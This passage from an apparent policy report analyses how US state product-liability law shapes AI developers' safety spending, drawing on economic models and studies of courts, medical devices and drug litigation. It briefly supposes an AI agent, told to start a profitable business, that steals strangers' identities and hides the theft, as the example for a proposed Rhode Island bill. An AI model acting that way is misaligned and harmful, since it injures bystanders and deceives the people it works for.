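Krauss (2002) argues in *Product Liability and Game Theory* that states have reason to be too strict, because the plaintiffs are local and the manufacturers mostly aren't. He describes this as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by favouring its own plaintiffs but all the states end up worse off.

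The calculation can reproduce this. Suppose that both states start with a share of 1, and the company charges one national price that covers its costs. Each state's residents then bear a net cost of $27.5 million, which is the price they pay plus the harm they suffer, minus the compensation they receive. If one state raises its share to 1.9, the company keeps the strong safeguard but raises its price everywhere. That state's net cost falls to about $21.9 million because its residents collect large awards that outsiders help pay for, and the other state's rises to about $33.1 million. If the other state also raises its share to 1.9, the company switches to the extreme safeguard, and each state's net cost is $32.5 million.

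These two arguments make opposite assumptions about prices. Being lenient to developers benefits a state only if its own residents get the lower price, while a state that is generous to plaintiffs gains only if outsiders share the higher one. Chatbots are usually free or sold at one national price, which fits Krauss's assumption better. But Krauss also assumes that the defendants are outsiders, and California has good reason to consider the jobs and taxes its AI companies provide. Wyoming's liability shield also shows that not all states favour plaintiffs.

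Krauss proposes that Congress make courts apply the law of the state where a product was first sold at retail, which would let companies set their prices in each state to reflect that state's law. For the woman in Georgia, that would presumably be Georgia law, which a Georgia court would apply anyway.

### Legal costs that don't depend on safety

Kevin Frazier, the Texas scholar who wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, has also argued against leaving AI liability to the states. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he observes that companies offer AI products nationwide and need more lawyers with each new state law. Engine makes the same point about start-ups in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), noting that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than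 1,500 AI-related bills in their 2026 sessions.

Suppose the company must spend $5 million on lawyers and paperwork whichever safeguard it chooses. Under the law of the place of injury, the strong safeguard now costs $50 million in total and the basic one $51 million. The company still chooses the strong one, because adding the same cost to every option doesn't change which is cheapest.

The legal bill can change which developers stay in business. A developer with a tenth of the large developer's size, harm and safeguard costs would pay $4.5 million for the strong safeguard and the remaining liability. The same legal bill would more than double that total, but would raise the large developer's costs by only 11%. If the small developer earned $8 million before these costs, it would have to close.

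Critics often object that state AI laws burden small companies more than large ones. When Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed an AI bill in 2025, he said that it put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups", according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025). Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, adds that large companies can absorb the costs of testing, audits, lawyers and insurance, while start-ups and nonprofits generally can't. The objection is strongest against laws that apply to companies of every size, and weaker against the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties apply only to larger companies.

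Fixed costs can also reduce safety if a company can't borrow. A start-up with $33 million in cash could afford the strong safeguard, but after paying $5 million in legal costs, it could afford only the basic one.

Other legal costs also rise with the number of injuries, which makes a company more careful. If it spends 20 cents on its own defence for every dollar of harm, its share of the harm effectively rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Its gain from choosing the strong safeguard over the basic one then grows from $1 million to $8 million.

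### Standards that companies can't predict

Frazier's other main complaint is that state bills rely on vague terms such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk". Negligence law has the same problem, because a developer doesn't know in advance what a jury will consider careful.

The calculation so far assumes that the company's share is the same whatever safeguard it chooses. Under negligence law, the company pays only if the jury finds it careless. If every court clearly treated the strong safeguard as careful enough, the company would choose it, spend $30 million and owe nothing. If the standard is vague, the company has some chance of having to pay whichever safeguard it chooses.

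Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out how this affects behaviour. Let x be the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) the harm to be expected at that level, and F(x) the probability that a court will hold the company liable. The company expects to pay F(x) × L(x). Let x* be the level of risk that is best for society. If the company goes slightly beyond x*, its expected profit changes at the rate

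[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that other people will bear because the company may escape liability, and it rewards taking too much risk. The part after the minus sign is the extra chance of having to pay for all the harm, including harm that a careful company would also have caused. It rewards taking too little risk. Depending on which part is larger, a vague standard can make a company either careless or excessively careful.

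Either result is possible for the chatbot company. Suppose juries are so erratic that it has a 40% chance of losing whichever safeguard it uses. The basic safeguard then costs $34 million in total and the strong one $40 million, so the company chooses the basic one.

Now suppose that juries notice differences in care, and that the company has a fifth option, slightly safer than the strong safeguard, which costs $35 million and leaves $22 million of harm. Half of all juries would find the strong safeguard careless, but only a fifth would find the safer one careless. Including expected damages, the strong safeguard costs the company $42.5 million and the safer one $39.4 million. The company chooses the safer one to reduce its risk of being found careless, although society would be $2 million better off with the strong one.

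Calfee and Craswell also qualify a familiar argument for punitive damages, that courts should double the damages if only half of the companies that cause harm ever have to pay. They show that doubling is right only if a careless company pays just for the harm its carelessness added. Courts often make it pay for all the harm, and the right multiplier is then smaller, possibly below 1. A plaintiff who defends a generous court because it makes up for people who never sue may therefore be asking for too much.

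Under the patchwork, a developer also may not know which state's law a court will apply. This uncertainty matters less if the company pays a fixed share of the harm. If the company is equally likely to pay a share of 1 or 0.2, its expected share is 0.6, the same as if half its users were in each state, and it still chooses the strong safeguard.

Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that greater legal uncertainty may barely change how carefully a company behaves but clearly reduces its profit. They assume that regulators punish serious violations more heavily than slight ones and give no reward for doing more than the law requires. They think the lost profit explains why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones. A developer may therefore have a good business reason to ask Congress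 for a single national standard, whether or not the standard would make its products safer.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer's own tests can give plaintiffs evidence that it knew of a risk, which may lead to punitive damages. If building the strong safeguard required research that raised the company's share of the remaining harm from 0.6 to 0.7, that safeguard would cost $47.5 million, and the company would choose the basic one at $46 million.

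Sharkey sees the opposite effect in drug cases, where lawsuits have uncovered unknown hazards and given manufacturers a reason to report risks promptly. But federal law requires drug makers to test their products before selling them, so they can't avoid creating much of the evidence, while AI developers have more freedom not to look for hazards.

### Weil's answer to Frazier

Weil replied to Frazier a week later that liability creates far fewer conflicts between states than regulation does. The basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere. Under strict liability, he argues, the conflicts disappear because the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It has no separate precautions to follow in each state and faces the same basic incentive everywhere.

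His example is a Rhode Island bill that he helped design. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it decides to steal strangers' identities and hide the theft. To make the developer pay, the victims would currently have to prove that it failed to take some specific precaution. Under the bill, they would have to prove only that a human who did the same thing would be liable, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen the agent's conduct. The bill covers only people who weren't using the system, so a similar law in Georgia would not help the woman with epilepsy.

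In the calculation, Weil is right about compliance. The strict and lax states differ only in the share of the harm the company must pay for, and neither imposes duties or filings. That removes most of the fixed cost that worries Frazier. But the company's incentives can still differ greatly between states. States with strict liability may disagree about damages caps, time limits and the victim's own fault, each of which changes the share. A company using a model-level safeguard averages the shares, but one using a product-level safeguard can protect one state's residents and neglect the other's, even if both states call their rule strict liability.

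Frazier's strongest fact is that companies build AI products for the whole country. In the calculation, this also makes the patchwork effective, because a company that can build only one version has to consider the strict state's law for every user. His case for uniformity is weaker. A single national share of 0.5 would lead the company to choose the basic safeguard, while the patchwork, which averages 0.6, leads it to choose the strong one. A national share of 1 would also produce the strong safeguard, even for measures that a company could limit to one state. The result depends more on how much the company must pay than on whether every state agrees. Weil accepts that there is an argument for a federal liability rule, but he objects to Congress removing the states' rules without replacing them.

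He also thinks strict liability is better at discouraging products that shouldn't be released at all. He notes that courts in negligence cases tend to ask whether a driver was texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Suppose the chatbot is worth only $40 million in total, and the company earns all of it. The chatbot shouldn't be released, because even with the best safeguard it costs society $55 million. If courts treat the strong safeguard as careful enough, the company spends $30 million, owes nothing and releases it. Under full strict liability, the company would lose money on the chatbot and wouldn't release it.

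Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find the release of a model itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug maker can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. He doubts that many judges would dismiss a suit against an AI developer on the ground that nobody could have predicted its model's dangerous behaviour.

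He also points out that developers don't receive all the benefits of their products, so making them pay for all the harm can keep useful products off the market. If the chatbot were worth $80 million to society but earned the company only $50 million, the company's costs under full strict liability would be $55 million, so it wouldn't release the chatbot. Under the patchwork's average share of 0.6, its costs would be $45 million and it would release the chatbot with the strong safeguard, so a lax state's law would improve the result.

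### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

The comparison of courts so far assumes that the company can pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses what happens when it can't. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose everything either way. They therefore have too little reason to be careful or to avoid dangerous activities.

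Suppose the $100 million of expected harm came from a single possible disaster that, without precautions, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would cause $100 billion in damage. The safeguards reduce that probability in the same proportions as before, and the company has $20 billion in assets.

The company owes $100 billion if every victim can use the strict state's law, $20 billion under the lax state's law, and $200 billion if a court doubles the strict state's damages. It pays $20 billion in each case, so its expected payment without safeguards is always $20 million. The basic safeguard would cost $10 million and still leave an expected payment of $12 million, for a total of $22 million, so the company takes no precautions whichever court hears the case.

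The choice still affects who gets the money. If half of the victims lived in each state and each state's law applied to its own residents, the company would owe $50 billion to victims in the strict state and $10 billion to those in the lax one. If the victims shared the company's assets in proportion to their claims, those in the strict state would get about $16.7 billion and those in the lax state about $3.3 billion.

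A richer company, with $60 billion in assets, would again respond to the law. It would choose the strong safeguard if the strict state's law applied to everyone, and no safeguard under the lax state's law. The problem concerns the disasters that the frontier laws address, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The woman's broken hip is far too small a loss for it to matter.

Shavell found that negligence law gives companies with limited assets more reason to be careful than strict liability does. A careful company escapes liability completely under negligence law, while under strict liability its care only makes a ruinous payment less likely. Ramakrishnan uses this to argue for negligence in AI cases. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. It could cut the risk to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million, or to 0.1% for $200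 million.

The most expensive option, at $200 million, is best for society by a wide margin. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the cheapest of the three, which costs it $60 million in all. Under negligence law, it would choose the $50 million option if courts clearly treated that as careful enough, because it would then owe nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives a significant incentive to choose the $200 million option, but on his own figures, a developer that looks only at expected costs wouldn't. It can't lose more than $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million even with no precautions. If courts required the $200 million option, the developer would ignore the standard.

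How much limited assets weaken care also depends largely on whether precautions make harm less likely or less severe (Dari Mattiacci 2003). A safeguard that halves the chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company also halves its expected loss from that disaster. Under strict liability, a safeguard that reduces the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion saves the company nothing if it would go bankrupt either way.

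Liability insurance could restore the incentive, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it, since much of the premium would cover losses they would never bear themselves. A state could make insurance a condition of offering a chatbot to its residents. If the company had to insure against the full $100 billion and the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected loss, the premium would be $100 million without safeguards and $25 million with the strong one. The strong safeguard would again be the company's cheapest choice, at $55 million including the premium. This works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company has less reason to be careful than before. Shavell (2005) also warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such requirements can shut out companies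 with few assets, including some that society would want to stay in business.

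## What the evidence shows about forums, liability and safety

Researchers have data on two of the questions behind the chatbot company's calculation: how much the choice of court changes what a defendant pays, and whether liability changes products. Their studies cover federal civil cases, patents, medical devices and prescription drugs, but not AI. The record on AI is short because most state laws on chatbots and frontier models took effect less than a year ago or haven't taken effect yet.

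### Whether the court changes the result

In about three million federal civil cases, plaintiffs won 58% of the judgments in cases that stayed where they were filed, but only 29% in cases that a judge had transferred to another federal court. Clermont and Eisenberg warned in *Simplifying the Choice of Forum* that this gap exaggerates the effect of a transfer. About 30% of the judgments in cases that stayed were defaults, compared with 4% after a transfer. Without defaults, plaintiffs won 41% of the judgments in cases that stayed and 27% after a transfer. After controlling for other differences between the cases, Clermont and Eisenberg concluded that a transfer reduces a plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to 40%.

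Clermont and Eisenberg were answering Steinberg's 1997 article, also called *Simplifying the Choice of Forum*, which argued that defaults explained almost the whole gap and that a transfer merely replaces the plaintiff's favourite court with the defendant's. The regression deals with the first objection. On the second, they replied that a defendant must persuade a judge that the new court is much better. This requirement makes the new court less partisan than the defendant's own choice, but it doesn't prove that its decisions are more accurate.

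In disputes between citizens of different states, transferring the case reduced the plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to 38%, and removing it from state to federal court reduced that chance to 39%. Neither step normally changes the governing law, so the judge, the jury and the cost of a distant lawsuit also seem to affect who wins.

If every claim against the chatbot company lost value in the same proportion, its liability share would fall from 0.6 to about 0.47, and it would choose the basic safeguard instead of the strong one. This estimate probably overstates the change, because defendants tend to remove the cases where they expect a federal court to help them most.

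Awards also depend on who chooses the judge. Tabarrok and Helland (1999), in *Court Politics*, suspected that elected judges favour local plaintiffs over companies from elsewhere, which have no vote. They examined more than 7,000 personal injury cases and separated the ten states where judges ran under party labels from the rest. Their summary in Regulation's *Exporting Tort Awards* gives these averages:

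| Defendant | States with party labels | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in another state | $652,720 | $384,540 |
| Defendant based in the state | $276,320 | $207,957 |

Out-of-state companies paid more than local ones everywhere, perhaps because they tend to be bigger, but the gap was about $200,000 wider in states where judges run under party labels. Federal judges, who serve for life, showed no such pattern when they applied the same states' laws, which suggests that the state courts rather than their laws caused the difference. In a follow-up, *The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards*, Helland and Tabarrok (2002) estimated that awards to local plaintiffs against out-of-state defendants were 42% higher in states with party labels and attributed about two-thirds of the increase to bias.

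A few very large awards account for most of the difference, so a typical case might end the same way in either kind of state. The data are also old. Arkansas and West Virginia, two of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, were among the ten states with partisan judicial elections but have since dropped party labels.

This bias is probably a minor attraction for most individual plaintiffs suing AI developers. The study classed California as a state that appoints its judges, and an AI company based in California is the local party there. A Georgian who sues OpenAI in San Francisco gives up any advantage a local plaintiff has over an outsider. The state attorneys general, who want local juries, have more to gain from the bias.

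### Courts that compete for cases

Some judges want more cases and adjust their procedures to attract them. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) describes the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, a district with no major city or technology company. Its share of the country's patent suits rose from 9% in 2009 to 44% in the first half of 2015. Part of the increase came from a 2011 law that multiplied the number of suits by stopping patent holders from suing many unrelated companies in one case.

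The judges there ended only 0.8% of patent cases by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, compared with 3.7% elsewhere. This helped patent holders, who won 72% of jury trials in the district versus 61% nationally. Plaintiffs could also largely choose their judge by picking a courthouse from a menu when they filed. Judge T. John Ward, who built up the patent docket, said he had "sought out patent cases".

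This is a case study, and friendly juries might have drawn plaintiffs even if the judges had done nothing. But tighter rules clearly had an effect. After the Supreme Court's *TC Heartland* decision (2017) limited where patent holders could sue, the district's share fell to about 10%, according to Patent Progress' *Forum Selling and Judge Shopping* (2020). Many suits then went to another Texas court, and Reilly later wrote that one judge in Waco was hearing 20% of the country's patent cases.

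An injured chatbot user has far fewer places to sue than a patent holder had. Patent holders could sue almost anywhere the product was sold, but under *Bristol-Myers Squibb* most injured people can't sue in a state where they weren't hurt and the company isn't based. Courts therefore have little chance to compete for their cases.

Forum-selection clauses could instead lead courts to compete for developers. Klerman and Reilly think competition can improve courts when two sophisticated businesses choose one together, but they are much less sure about other contracts. X chose the Northern District of Texas for its users' lawsuits on its own, so a judge there who wanted more of these cases would have a reason to please X. No study shows that any judge there has favored X for this reason.

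### Whether liability makes products safer

The most relevant study of products, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device manufacturers from 1995 to 2020, combining records of mass lawsuits with applications to the Food and Drug Administration. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new device of the same kind. Its competitors in that category also slowed down, by about half as much. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the slowdown didn't spread to other kinds of device.

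Devices introduced during or after a lawsuit seemed safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and companies filed more safety patents during the litigation. But Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have stopped using the devices on their sickest patients, which would make new versions look safer than they were.

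After the Supreme Court's 2008 preemption decision in *Riegel*, the balloon catheter case, lawsuits over the most strictly reviewed medical devices declined, and the remaining suits were no longer associated with fewer new products. The study doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off. It suggests that a federal ceiling on AI liability could speed up new products by removing lawsuits, including ones that would have made those products safer.

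A developer can retrain a chatbot much faster than a manufacturer can redesign a heart valve, so lawsuits needn't delay AI products as long as they delay medical devices. AI also has no regulator comparable to the FDA. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* argues that shielding drug makers from lawsuits may benefit society when a regulator checks their products first, but may do harm without one. By that reasoning, protecting AI developers from liability is riskier than protecting makers of approved devices.

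The drug industry shows how hard it is to generalize about the effects of liability. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* found no evidence that either the benefits or the harms of drug liability are widespread. Nearly all the plausible examples of products disappearing or becoming more expensive dated from before 1990.

### When the supplier pays

Liability can also make a company leave a market. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Many large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers of any kind, because these sales were a small part of their revenue.

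Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. DuPont's own research on polymers was not harmed. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

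Galasso and Luo think this could happen again in AI, since a few large companies supply models to many start-ups that couldn't pay a large judgment. If Georgia's courts held model developers liable for what a start-up's medical chatbot told patients, a developer might refuse to license its model for medical uses. But DuPont sold a general-purpose material and knew little about jaw surgery, while a model developer can train its model to avoid dangerous medical advice, so making the developer liable could prevent injuries in a way that suing DuPont could not.

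Shifting liability to a supplier can also make the companies it supplies less careful. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) compared prescriptions per doctor's visit in states with and without caps on punitive damages, which patients win mostly from drug companies. Where doctors' liability was uncapped, states without a punitive damages cap had 7.4% more prescriptions per visit than states with one. Where doctors' liability was capped, they had 5.2% fewer. The paper's proposed explanation for the increase is that patients who can win more from the manufacturer seek less from the doctor, who then prescribes more freely.

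A start-up that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is in a position like the doctor's. But the study measured prescriptions, not injuries, and an extra prescription may help the patient.

### What AI developers have done

Leading developers generally publish a single company-wide safety framework, but state law isn't the only reason. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs by May 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic added a separate framework to comply with it. That framework covers how the company tests and secures its models, and those models are the same for users in San Francisco and Atlanta.

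The European Union's July 2025 voluntary code of practice for developers also asks for such a framework. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, see a global convergence on the idea. A developer with European customers would therefore have good reason to write one even if California had no law.

The framework duties in New York and Illinois haven't started, so nobody knows yet whether regulators there and in California will accept the same document. They probably will, because the requirements are so similar. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California carries out its law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

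Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. The hack seems a more likely reason for the change than anything in the law. OpenAI may also prefer that other states copy one strong state law rather than pass different ones.

Protections for children are a better test of the incentive model because companies could easily limit them to particular states, but OpenAI and Character.AI didn't. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later and began estimating users' ages in January 2026, and it applied both measures far beyond California. Character.AI stopped letting anyone under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots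 in November 2025, about a year after the *Garcia* suit began in Florida.

The timing doesn't prove that lawsuits or state laws caused these changes. California's chatbot law passed in October 2025 but didn't take effect until January 2026. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered both companies to explain how they protected children, and senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its decision. Parents and journalists were also paying close attention. Character.AI said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so excluding them everywhere lost it relatively few users.

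Other companies have withheld products or features from users in particular states. After Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025, the makers of Ash, a therapy app, blocked users there, while some competitors changed nothing. In 2018, Google's art app could match a selfie with a painting, but not for users in Illinois or Texas, which both restrict the collection of facial data.

xAI has done both. In January 2026, after an outcry over fake sexual images, its sister company X announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Later in the year, xAI changed Grok in Minnesota because of the state's ban.

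### What the patchwork costs

Few studies measure the high compliance costs often predicted in the debate over preemption. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warns of multiplying burdens but doesn't estimate what companies would pay. It does note a cost to the state of Virginia, which would have needed at least three more enforcement officers under a bill its governor vetoed.

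Some advocates of preemption cite the number of state AI bills. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put it at 1,200 in March 2026. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) found that states enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, and that only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Of 276 laws passed from 2023 to 2025, 33 contained rules for developers or companies that use AI, and those came from 12 states. Hayden wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which favours strong protections for children, but a count of laws is easy to check.

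The picture may have changed since then. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) agreed that most of the 2025 bills were harmless, but warned in January that many of the new bills had real consequences and took different approaches to the same subject. Neither count shows how much a company would have to spend, since one law on training could cost more than a hundred laws on school computers.

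The largest cost estimate comes from privacy law. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that supports federal preemption of state privacy laws, estimated that fifty different state laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. It extrapolated from estimates for individual states' laws and could not observe how much companies would save by adopting one policy for the whole country. Those savings are the main point in dispute.

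California's privacy agency estimated in 2024 that its proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, and it later narrowed the rules. Most of the benefit it estimated was from reduced cybercrime. The European study that Perault and Ramaswamy cited measured companies' profits. None of these estimates measures how many injuries an AI law prevents, so none can establish whether the patchwork of state laws is worth its cost.

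### How well the model's assumptions hold up

The calculation assumed that a company's liability share could be five times as high in one state as in another, but the measured differences between courts are much smaller. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that moving an average case from a state without party labels to one with them raised the expected award by 23%. That would raise a share of 0.5 to about 0.6, enough to move the company from the basic safeguard to the strong one, but only because 0.5 is close to the threshold. Larger gaps have to come from differences in the law, such as Georgia's rule that a plaintiff who is half to blame gets nothing.

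The calculation also assumed that a company facing liability picks the cheapest safeguard and keeps selling its product. The device makers became more careful in some ways, but they also delayed new products, and DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for implants. A model developer could respond similarly by refusing risky customers. That would reduce harm, but some useful products would be lost.

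Whether companies offer one version everywhere seems to depend on the product. Safety frameworks and the new protections for minors are consistent with companies doing so. But Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, so a second model isn't always too expensive. A developer that can maintain separate models for adults and children could probably maintain one for a large state if that state's law made it worthwhile.

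The calculation predicts that companies will limit cheap product-level measures to the states that demand them. Ash and Grok in Minnesota fit that prediction, but parental controls don't. Companies may be more willing to treat states differently when a law takes away something customers want than when leaving out a protection would look bad to the press or a jury. Only a handful of cases support that guess.

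Nobody has measured whether careful and careless companies face the same legal costs, as the calculation assumed. Galasso and Luo suspect that device makers put off redesigns during lawsuits because plaintiffs might use a redesign as evidence that the old version was defective. Federal courts generally don't allow such evidence, but the California Supreme Court allowed it in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A developer sued in a California state court might therefore have a reason to delay a safer model. That risk evidently didn't stop OpenAI from introducing parental controls soon after the Raines sued it there.

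Lawsuits also depend on what the public can find out. For twenty years, the FDA let manufacturers report some injuries and malfunctions to a database it didn't publish. Public reports made lawsuits over a device more likely, but unpublished reports did not. SB 53 exempts critical incident reports from public-records requests, so they may do little to raise a developer's liability share. The frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to publish could do more.

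The evidence is thinnest on disasters that would bankrupt a developer. Vitek's bankruptcy came after the harm, so it can't show whether a company with more money would have been more careful. Vitek's patients sued DuPont, which shows that victims look for someone else who can pay. If a start-up's chatbot injured thousands of people, they would probably sue the company that supplied the model.
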